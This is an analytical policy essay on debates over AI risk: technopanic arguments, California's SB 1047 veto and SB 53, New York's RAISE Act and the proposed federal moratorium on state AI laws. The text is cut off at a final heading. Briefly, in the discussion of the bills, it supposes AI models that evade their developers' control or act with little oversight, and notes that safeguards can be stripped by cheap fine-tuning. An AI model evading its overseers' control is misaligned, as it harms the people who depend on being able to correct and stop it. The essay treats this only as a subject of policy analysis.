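Thierer replied to the letter on the blog Technology Liberation Front, where he said this technopanic was growing faster than any he had seen in 31 years of working on technology policy. He had also written an essay with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Messerole of the Brookings Institution. They argued that civil-rights law, consumer protection and the power to recall defective products already covered much of what AI might do, and that government could develop new tools as actual problems arose. This approach works well for a biased lending program but less well for a model whose developer has released the files, because no agency can recall copies from thousands of private computers.

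The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a second warning on May 30, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and other prominent people signed it, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The sentence gave no estimate of the danger and proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

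The statement appeared four weeks after the tech panic report. A believer in the cycle could read it as the height of hysteria, while others could read it as the considered view of people who knew the technology well. The cycle's four stages offer no way to decide which reading is correct.

### Thierer on existential risk

In June, Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, made a different case for R Street. He did complain about threat inflation, especially when people use "existential" for things like the effect of social media on society. But most of his argument is about whether anyone could enforce a halt:

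1. Great powers will not stop developing AI while their rivals continue, openly or in secret.
2. A halt would mean controlling computing power, which is harder to control than uranium because it has countless legitimate uses and software is easy to copy.
3. Serious enforcement would require mass surveillance or a powerful global regulator.
4. Such a regime could itself lead to war or tyranny.

In a blog post that September (Technology Liberation Front, 2023), he called authoritarian control over computing and science "a very real existential risk" and described the existential risk from powerful AI as hypothetical. He preferred professional codes, constant talks between governments, and "soft law", meaning norms without legal force.

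This argument is stronger than the one based on the panic cycle because it doesn't depend on the fear being exaggerated. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could accept all four steps and conclude only that the world is in serious trouble.

For the second step, Thierer cited a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. That is true of small models, but training a successor to GPT-4 takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which governments can count more easily than he implied. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so any fixed limit on computing would weaken over time. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by proposing a worldwide ceiling that governments would keep lowering.

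Thierer's main historical evidence is the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end before the century was out unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived.

Russell was clearly too confident, but one good outcome is weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year from 1951 to 2000. The chance of getting through all 50 years would have been

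0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the world would more likely than not have survived a risk that most people would consider intolerable. Governments also did a good deal to reduce the danger. Thierer notes that the number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, and he accepts that nobody can measure how much of the credit belongs to treaties.

### The Abundance Institute's primer

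Weiss-Blatt and colleagues published their primer on the AI technopanic in May 2024, with Thierer as one of the three authors. They granted that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly, but much of their evidence consists of quotations from people who did not. Some of the rhetoric was extreme. Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" and suggested that activists vandalise the offices of Microsoft and OpenAI.

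The primer also cites an editor at the Guardian who said that an article on worst cases for AI had attracted five times as many readers as one on best cases. Editors who notice such numbers have a reason to commission more articles about worst cases.

The evidence about politicians is weaker. The paper counts more than 90 AI bills in American state legislatures by the summer of 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. It presents these as a response to the panic but doesn't show how many related to extinction, and its own examples suggest other motives. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley's proposals concerned privacy, children and foreign adversaries. Britain is a clearer case, because the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce two months after he wrote a widely read article against "God-like AI".

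The primer and the Center's report also disagree about whether fear of AI repeats earlier panics. Grady and Castro title one of their three lessons "This Time Is Not Different". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues borrow Grady and Castro's chart of the cycle but call the reaction against AI "unprecedented", because nobody had blamed Facebook for wiping out humanity. If the reaction is unprecedented, the panics over jazz and dime novels are a poor guide to how it will end.

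### Cases in which the fears failed

The three histories all end well, which is a problem for a theory meant to help with cases whose outcome is still unknown. Grady and Castro chose books, records and films because, like generative AI, each made new content cheap and plentiful. The comparison is sensible for worries about bad novels, corrupted youth or unemployed illustrators, but it has little bearing on whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control.

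Leaded petrol went through similar stages. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new fuel additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Newspapers called it "loony gas", several places banned it, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed and the fear faded as drivers got used to the fuel. An observer using the panic cycle in 1935 would have put leaded petrol in the Moving On stage. It continued to damage children's brains for decades, and the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s.

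Asbestos was similar. British factory inspectors reported the danger of its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. In both cases people became comfortable with the material long before they understood the harm, because the harm was slow and hard to trace. A decline in fear shows that people are used to a technology, but not that it is safe.

To find out how often alarms are false, a researcher would have to list them when people first raise them and then wait to see which prove right. Nobody seems to have done this for technology in general. In a related exercise, the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment and confirmed that only four were false. That list is also biased, since the agency favours precaution and the cases don't include alarms about novels or jazz. Still,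 the findings are relevant to any argument that cites old newspaper warnings about bicycles.

Some of the fears in the three histories were also partly right. Grady and Castro say that records did not replace live music, and concert revenue is much higher than in the 1970s. Yet sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930. The union gave up its recording ban only in return for royalties, so a settlement helped end that dispute, along with growing familiarity. The fear of films faded after a great deal of regulation. British film censors had two rules in 1913 and seven by 1926, and some towns banned *Scarface*. People may have relaxed because they had got used to films, because officials had dealt with their worst concerns, or both.

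Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' electricity example has the same problem. They warn of what would have happened if policymakers had acted on the early panic over electric power, but New York did act. After live overhead wires killed several people in the late 1880s, the city cut many of them down and made companies put their lines underground, and electric power still thrived.

### Recognising a panic before it ends

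The signs of the Rising Panic stage are alarmed experts, dramatic headlines and legislative hearings. These are about as likely to appear whether or not the danger is real, so they are little evidence either way.

The institutes have also been inconsistent about which stage AI is in. In January 2018, Atkinson put it in the Rising Panic stage. Grady and Castro describe 2017 to 2020 as part of generative AI's Trusting Beginnings stage, with the panic starting in 2022. Treating generative AI as a different technology from AI in general could explain the discrepancy, but an analyst who can define the technology freely can put it in almost any stage.

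More fundamentally, the advice to wait relies on a cycle that doesn't allow for warnings that turn out to be true. The report defines the last stage as one in which "the tech apocalypse never arrives". If a fear is correct, that stage never comes, and legislators who follow the advice never act.

Even when the fears are false, the wait can be very long. These are the approximate dates in the three histories:

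| Technology | Early alarm | Height of fear | Fear fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed books | 1490s | 1863 to 1897 | Early 1900s |
| Recorded sound | 1878 | 1920s | 1940s |
| Motion pictures | 1907 | 1920s | 1930s |

The quickest case took about 25 years, though Thierer had conjectured in 2013 that digital panics "peak and fizzle out faster" than older ones.

Thierer's own test for a warning is different and also too strict. On September 14, 2023, he joined Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, on a webinar panel whose transcript the Brookings Institution (2023) published. In Digital Future Daily's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he complained that people he had debated there were "unable to show conclusively how their fears might happen". Nobody can show conclusively what a future machine will do. Ten years earlier, Thierer had objected to the precautionary principle on the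 same grounds, that an innovator can never prove the absence of harm. If demanding proof of safety is unfair, so is demanding proof of danger, and both sides have to argue about probabilities.

### When the developers give the warning

In the Center's three histories, the people raising the alarm were mostly competitors or outsiders, such as monks, musicians and clergymen. In 2023, however, the people warning about AI included some of its inventors and the heads of companies that sold it.

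Grady and Castro count some insiders among their crusaders. They call them "Prodigal Tech Bros", executives who turn against their former employers and start a new career as critics. The label doesn't fit Altman, who was still running OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues offer a fuller explanation. They accuse non-profits of "Panic-as-a-Business", or using fear to raise donations, and companies of "AI Panic Marketing", which makes a product look powerful by making it frightening. They quote the Google researcher François Chollet, who said that making people fear your work is a good way to persuade them that it is powerful.

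Marketing is a plausible motive for a chief executive, but much less so for Bengio, a university professor with no chatbot to sell, or for Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. The two explanations together are also a little too convenient, because they would dismiss every warning, whether from outsiders who need donations or insiders who want customers.

Motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, whoever makes it. Open Philanthropy has spent nearly half a billion dollars on the danger of rogue AI, according to a Washington Post report that the primer cites. Technology companies, which would rather avoid regulation, help fund ITIF. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would exclude most of the people in the debate.

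Hinton's expertise does not prove him right either. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, and ten years later hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. His warnings about extinction could also be wrong, but they deserve a reply that addresses the technology rather than how people once felt about dime novels.

### The case for waiting

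The best defence of the institutes is that legislators cannot investigate every warning, so they need a rule of thumb, and fearful predictions about technology have usually been wrong. A legislator who had ignored every scare about novels, jazz, comics and video games would have been right nearly every time. According to Grady and Castro, Yudkowsky once expected superhuman machines to end humanity by 2021.

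Hasty laws also do damage. In 1996 Congress tried to remove "indecent" material from the internet with the Communications Decency Act, and the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions a year later because they restricted free speech. In 2006, during the MySpace scare, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted for a bill to keep social networks out of schools and libraries, but the bill died in the Senate. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy campaigners wanted to stop it from matching advertisements to the words in people's emails. Thierer points out that Gmail had about 425 million users by mid-2012, and that a free service on that scale might never have existed if the campaigners had won.

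Nuclear power may be the example where exaggerated fear did the most harm. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that fear of nuclear weapons spread to reactors and held back a clean source of energy for decades, and that closing existing plants causes more deaths than it prevents.

Thierer also warned that constant alarm makes the public stop listening. This matters to people who worry about extinction, because a movement that predicts disaster every year will have less credibility when it has good evidence.

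All this supports writing laws slowly, aiming them at specific harms and giving them expiry dates, but not freezing every rule about generative AI until people have stopped worrying. Some rules, such as a duty to report serious accidents, mainly produce information, and a government that wants evidence before it acts has good reason to adopt those early.

### Fear and familiarity since 2023

Polls can test one prediction of the cycle, that fear will fall as people get to know the technology. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues were confident that "the hysteria calms down" at some point, and the polls they collected provide a baseline.

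In a Monmouth University poll, the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2023. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The primer blames extreme rhetoric and the press coverage of it. This may explain some of the increase in the Pew figures, but the Monmouth results came out on February 15, 2023, five weeks before the pause letter and one day before the New York Times published the conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that the primer treats as the turning point. Much of the worry about extinction therefore predated both.

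Americans have since become far more familiar with AI. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

Concern has not fallen much in response. When Pew repeated its question in June 2025, 50 percent were still more concerned than excited, almost the same as two years earlier. The AP-NORC results appeared under the headline *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That poll is not directly comparable with Monmouth's, because thinking that AI is moving too fast is not the same as fearing extinction, but the public still seems worried.

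A defender of the cycle could argue that using AI a few times a year is not real familiarity, and that fear will decline once most people use it every day. That is possible, and in the three histories the decline took decades. But people may also have become familiar with AI and found some of their worries justified. Grady and Castro did not say when the fear would start to fall, so these polls cannot disprove their prediction, but a legislator who took their advice in 2023 would not yet have seen the decline.

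## California's frontier AI safety bills, 2024 and 2025

In 2023 the Center for Data Innovation advised legislators to leave generative AI alone until the public had calmed down. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers to test the largest AI models for the ability to cause a catastrophe. Writers at ITIF, R Street, the Abundance Institute and the American Enterprise Institute opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September but said the danger was real. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill addressing the same danger.

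### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill changed considerably in the legislature. The final version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. According to estimates in Rinehart's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that computing and Google's Gemini Ultra about half. The bill was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

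It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, have a way to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

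The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum was $10 million and then $30 million, plus any damages. The bill also protected whistleblowers and made data centres identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

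Supporters disagreed about how large a danger the bill was meant to address. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), praised the bill as oversight of a technology that could escape control, "potentially resulting in human extinction". But Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that "Terminator" risks were not the focus. He was thinking of new pathogens and attacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. The bill's definitions fit his description better than the committee's, although the clause on models acting with little oversight covers a limited loss of control.

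### Harms that had not happened

On August 27, 2024, R Street and seven other groups, several of them trade associations, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), they called the harms "entirely theoretical", correctly noting that nobody had used a general AI model to cause mass casualties. But the good record of existing models was limited reassurance about larger ones. The groups also cited research concluding that models like ChatGPT pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills on their own. This is beside the point, since a terrorist could get useful help from a model that cannot learn on its own.

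Rinehart was more careful. He called the assumption that advanced models would be a threat "highly contested" and said experts had not agreed on the safety measures the bill would impose.

Wiener answered that the developers themselves took the danger seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with such weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, went further in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. The evidence Wiener cited concerned only what models might soon do.

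The disagreement was over whether to legislate before a catastrophe occurred. The committee's analysis quoted the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, which warned that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". R Street thought early rules would certainly do damage, while the harm they were meant to prevent might never occur.

### Regulating uses and not models

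R Street objected most strongly to regulating the model itself, because the same model can write a poem or a computer virus and its developer cannot foresee everything users will ask of it. R Street thought government should instead write rules for particular applications, such as medical software, and punish people who misuse AI. R Street's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* called this the most important principle of AI regulation. It quoted Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, who warned against policies that focus "on mechanisms instead of on outcomes".

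The principle has advantages. A rule against unfair lending applies whatever software the bank uses, and legislators don't have to rewrite it when engineers find a new way to train models. It also doesn't restrict harmless uses.

Prosecuting users who cause harm works much less well for the harms in SB 1047. Killing people with a biological weapon is already a crime, but prosecuting the killer does nothing for the victims. If a model acts on its own, there may be no user to prosecute. Only the developer can test a model before outsiders get it. R Street's own examples of good regulation include the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it.

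Wiener denied that the bill exposed developers to much new liability. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a July letter to the two investment firms, Wiener (2024) pointed out that anyone harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer. Under the bill, he said, only the attorney general could sue, and only if the developer had skipped the required precautions and a catastrophe followed. This slightly understated the bill's reach, because the attorney general could also sue over an imminent threat. He added that the large companies had already promised the White House to do the kind of testing the bill required.

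Several of the institutes' writers worried about liability. In a comment on a September 2024 petition, *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable care, so the safest legal strategy would be to copy everyone else. He said the resulting "AI Safety monoculture" would make AI less safe. The bill partly supported his argument, since it directed courts to consider how a developer's safety plan compared with those of similar developers. But the same comparison would have given a developer with a better plan than its rivals a better defence.

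Rinehart attacked the same standard with a formula that American courts use for negligence. A company must take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident. He quoted a blog commenter who put the loss at $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, and the probability of doom at 10 percent. By this reckoning the law would demand any precaution that cost less than $10 trillion, which Rinehart called absurd.

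But P should be only the risk that the particular precaution removes. A precaution that lowers the chance of disaster by one in a million is worth

0.000001 × $100 trillion = $100 million

This is still as much as the minimum cost of training a covered model. And nobody knows the true value of P, so Rinehart had good reason to doubt that courts could apply the standard consistently.

### Open-source developers

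Some companies make their AI models open source, publishing the files so that anyone can run and modify them. In June 2024, Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation and Adam Thierer of R Street signed a letter to the legislature, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). They said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier, because developers would be liable for what other people did with their models.

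They also objected to a rule in the early versions that let developers avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying, before training, that a model would not be dangerous. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) had already pointed out that developers would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. The committee removed the rule in June, quoting the same complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce. The change made the bill more workable but also stricter, since every covered model now needed a safety plan.

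Some of the public criticism was wrong. R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* claimed that a state agency could use a "kill switch" at its sole discretion, and that developers who guessed wrong about modified versions of their models could be tried for perjury. The June version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and a court would issue any shutdown order. As Wiener pointed out, perjury requires a deliberate lie.

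The committee's analysis contains a better argument for the institutes' side. Under the bill, the person who modified a model became responsible for it only after a very large amount of extra training. In the final version, that training had to cost more than $10 million. Yet OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after extra training on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of words. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training took 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone else could therefore remove a model's safeguards for very little money, while the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent this. The committee doubted that developers could guarantee safety under these conditions.

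Gandhi replied that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for it, but that does not address cheaper modifications. The final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that difference matters. But a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its files, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised against publishing. The institutes were probably right that SB 1047 would have discouraged the open release of the most capable models. However, some discouragement may be good if strangers can easily make those models dangerous.

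### A state law with national effects

ITIF wanted national standards that would preempt, or displace, state laws. It said the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute was already doing good work. Rinehart argued that if the models were as dangerous as some people claimed, they were a matter for the federal government. This argument is strong in principle, since a pathogen could spread across state lines and following fifty different laws would be expensive for companies.

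R Street complained that the bill would reach companies outside California. Wiener considered this an advantage, because a company that moved to Miami or Austin would still have to comply unless it stopped doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

His main reply was that Congress was not acting. Apart from the law against TikTok, he said, it had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi added that Congress could override California at any time, and the bill itself would not apply where federal law preempted it. In 2024, the realistic alternative to a California law was voluntary commitments from developers. The AI Safety Institute was a weak substitute for a law. R Street noted that Congress had not formally authorised it, and developers shared their models with it voluntarily.

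### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) agreed with some of the institutes' objections and rejected others.

| Objection | Newsom's position |
|---|---|
| The risk is hypothetical | Disagreed, but wanted rules based on evidence |
| The bill regulates models and not uses | Largely agreed |
| The size threshold is arbitrary | Agreed, partly because dangerous small models would escape |
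| The bill would harm open-source developers | Did not mention them |
| A state should not set national policy | Disagreed |

Newsom sided with Wiener on catastrophic risk. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action," he wrote. He said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

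Governor Newsom came closest to R Street's position when he complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This criticism would make sense for a law about hiring software, but it fits SB 1047 poorly because a person could use AI to design a pathogen at home, outside any recognised high-risk setting.

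The joint letter had criticized the threshold because a competitor could soon train a similar model more cheaply and escape regulation. Newsom worried instead that models below the threshold might be dangerous, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". That is a reason to regulate more models or to choose them differently, but hardly a reason to regulate none.

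R Street's article on the veto quoted Newsom's words about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" as his reason for rejecting the bill. It left out the start of that sentence in his veto message, which warns that smaller models may become "equally or even more dangerous". It also left out his refusal to wait for a catastrophe. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough, but welcomed the governor's agreement that the risks were real. Castro pointed to the other AI bills Newsom had signed, which the European Audiovisual Observatory described as mainly about deepfakes and digital likenesses.

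The overlap does not show that Newsom took his arguments from the institutes. In an August letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren had also criticised the bill's focus on "hypothetical risks" and warned about open-source models. Much of the technology industry was also lobbying for a veto.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models. The group finished its report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

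| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with a duty of reasonable care | Yes, but the developer chooses its standards |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown ability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
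| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

In a July 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "light-touch approach". Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but the state doesn't tell them what to do about those risks. A company with a weak plan could comply by publishing it and following it.

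The subject of the law did not change, however. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) presented the bill as a successor to SB 1047's attempt to prevent catastrophic harms. The law Newsom signed is more explicit in one respect than the bill he vetoed, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The institutes' framing may have narrowed the remedy, but it did not stop California from legislating on catastrophic risk.

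The state still chose to regulate models. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the threshold missed the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which government tests had found far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. It also warned that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the threshold. Both points suggest that computing power is a poor guide to danger, as the institutes and Newsom had argued. Starting in 2027, however, the law requires a yearly state report on whether to change the threshold.

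Critics of SB 1047 responded to its successor, SB 53, in different ways. Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow, wrote in August 2025 that the drafters of SB 53 had shown restraint and a respect for technical reality. Thierer had by then turned to Congress, where he supported a federal pause on state AI laws that could have blocked the bill.

### New York and Virginia

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, like her counterpart in California, wanted a milder law on catastrophic risk, and she signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

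Virginia's HB 2094 is a better test of R Street's principle, because it would have regulated uses of AI. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. R Street still opposed it in Thierer's testimony and letter of early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March.

In its article on the SB 1047 veto, R Street had already said that bills of this type, modelled on a Colorado law, "raise many of the same concerns" because they require companies to assess and audit their systems before anyone has shown a harm. R Street's deeper objection is evidently to rules that apply in advance, whether to models or to uses, so a legislator who took its advice to regulate uses could still expect it to testify against the bill.

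## The proposal to suspend state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

On May 29, 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, Adam Thierer proposed on R Street's website that Congress temporarily bar states from regulating AI. A moratorium would spare institutes that opposed state AI bills from fighting them one at a time in dozens of states every year. A year later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year version. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but Republicans revived the idea within months. By June 2026 it was part of a bipartisan draft law that would also impose safety duties on the companies building the most capable models.

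### From a post to a committee

Thierer called his idea a "learning period moratorium". The 2023 pause letter had asked companies to stop training large models, and he replied that a pause was most needed on "overzealous regulatory proposals". During the learning period, Congress would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, forbid new licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and preempt state and local rules that hindered a national market.

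Thierer expected the suspension to give small firms and open-source developers breathing space, and to give officials time to find out which problems needed rules. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and much else would still apply to AI. States would keep control of education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer admitted that drawing the line would be hard because AI touches almost every field, and he suggested agreements among the states in case a national framework proved unworkable.

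Six days later, Thierer presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He attached the whole post to his testimony (Thierer 2024), which put it in the official record. But the committee only studies the economy and cannot send bills to the floor.

The next year, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for comments on a possible privacy law and included a question about state AI laws. Thierer (2025) replied on April 3 with *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which answered only the AI question. He now described the moratorium as second best. He wrote that Congress should ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively, but that it might not be able to agree on what a national framework should contain. With a moratorium, Congress could stop the states without first agreeing on a replacement. This made the idea easier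 to propose, but the lack of a replacement later became the main complaint against it.

The comments repeated the two benefits from the 2024 post word for word. They recommended that the moratorium cover at least state rules on the power of frontier models, and that Congress consider extending it to state laws against AI discrimination, such as Colorado's.

On April 8, Thierer (2025) testified to a House science subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whom R Street had quoted against SB 1047. The fifth item on his eight-point checklist was a national framework that "preempts or puts a moratorium on" state proposals. On May 14, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of H.R. 1, a large tax and spending bill. When Thierer testified to one of the committee's subcommittees on May 21, he could only defend the clause, since the committee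 had already approved it. The full House passed the bill the next day.

### What changed on the way into the bill

In June 2025, R Street published *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide to the clause by Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained that the clause would stop states and cities from enforcing any law that specifically regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause is narrower than Thierer's earlier proposals in some respects and much broader in others.

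| | Post, May 2024 | Comments, April 2025 | H.R. 1 clause, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments bound | Federal, state and local | Federal, state and local | State and local only |
| Length | Not specified | "Time-limited", no number | Ten years |
| Rules blocked | New regulators, licences, open-ended liability, conflicting state rules | New AI mandates, at least those on frontier models | New and existing laws aimed at AI or automated decisions |
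| Exceptions | Education, insurance, law enforcement, general laws | Existing laws and targeted rules for particular sectors | Laws that help AI spread, and laws that treat AI like comparable systems |

The bill kept the post's basic idea of a temporary freeze that leaves general laws alone, but not its limit on new federal rules or its exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement. The statutory language that Frazier and Thierer quote has little in common with Thierer's own phrasing.

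The most important change from Thierer's proposal was that the clause would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. Thierer had asked for a pause on new rules, which would have left people with whatever protection they had.

The definitions were also very broad. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. An ordinary credit score seems to fit. The clause did not define "regulating", and Frazier and Thierer expected courts to argue about its meaning.

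The clause left less room for transparency rules than the original proposal. In 2024 Thierer had listed "transparency and education-based measures" among the less restrictive options still open to governments. According to the guide, the clause would have covered at least state rules on how companies document their AI. Arguably, Thierer's post allowed laws like California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish a safety plan and report accidents, but the clause would have frozen them.

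*US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, a news item that the R Street Institute reposted, credits Thierer with proposing the idea the year before. The documents show that the relevant committee had his proposal six weeks before it voted, but they don't show who drafted the clause or why.

### Counting the bills

Thierer's main evidence of an emergency was the number of AI bills, which he updated as he went along.

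| When | Number | What he said it counted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 700 | Federal and state proposals |
| April 3, 2025 | More than 900 | Bills introduced across the country by the end of March |
| April 8, 2025 | Almost 1,000 | State and local proposals pending |
| May 2025 | Over 1,000 | AI-related bills introduced so far that year |
| September 2025 | More than 1,000 | AI-related bills pending |

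The 2024 post linked its figure to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. The later sourcing is poor. Thierer cited only a February 13 blog post by Dean Ball for the figure of over 1,000 in his May 2025 testimony, and that post cannot support a count through May. In September, he cited an article that he and Frazier had written in May. Most legislatures had finished their sessions for the year by September, so many of the bills he called pending were no longer advancing.

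The total is probably about right, since 900 bills by March could easily have become 1,000 by May, but it is a bad measure of the burden on companies. More than 100 of the 700 proposals in 2024 were in Congress, which preempting the states would not affect. A bill can count as AI-related because it bans sexual deepfakes or sets up a study commission. Most bills also fail to become law, as SB 1047 and Virginia's HB 2094 did.

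A company's costs depend on how far complying with one state's law also satisfies the others. If one state wants accident reports within 15 days and another within three, a developer that reports within three days satisfies both, and the 15-day law adds little cost. If each state requires its own audit to its own standard, the developer must pay for each one. The number of bills does not show which situation is more common.

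Thierer had better evidence in the text of the bills. In his April comments, he pointed out that state proposals defined terms such as "consequential decisions", "substantial factors" and "high-risk" inconsistently. Many also had different definitions of AI. A start-up selling hiring software in ten states might need a lawyer just to find out which laws applied to it. He could also quote Democrats. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had warned about a patchwork of state laws when he signed his state's AI law in 2024, and he later endorsed a federal moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said in September 2025, three months before she signed the RAISE Act, that different rules in each state were no "model for inspiring innovation".

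### Brussels and Sacramento

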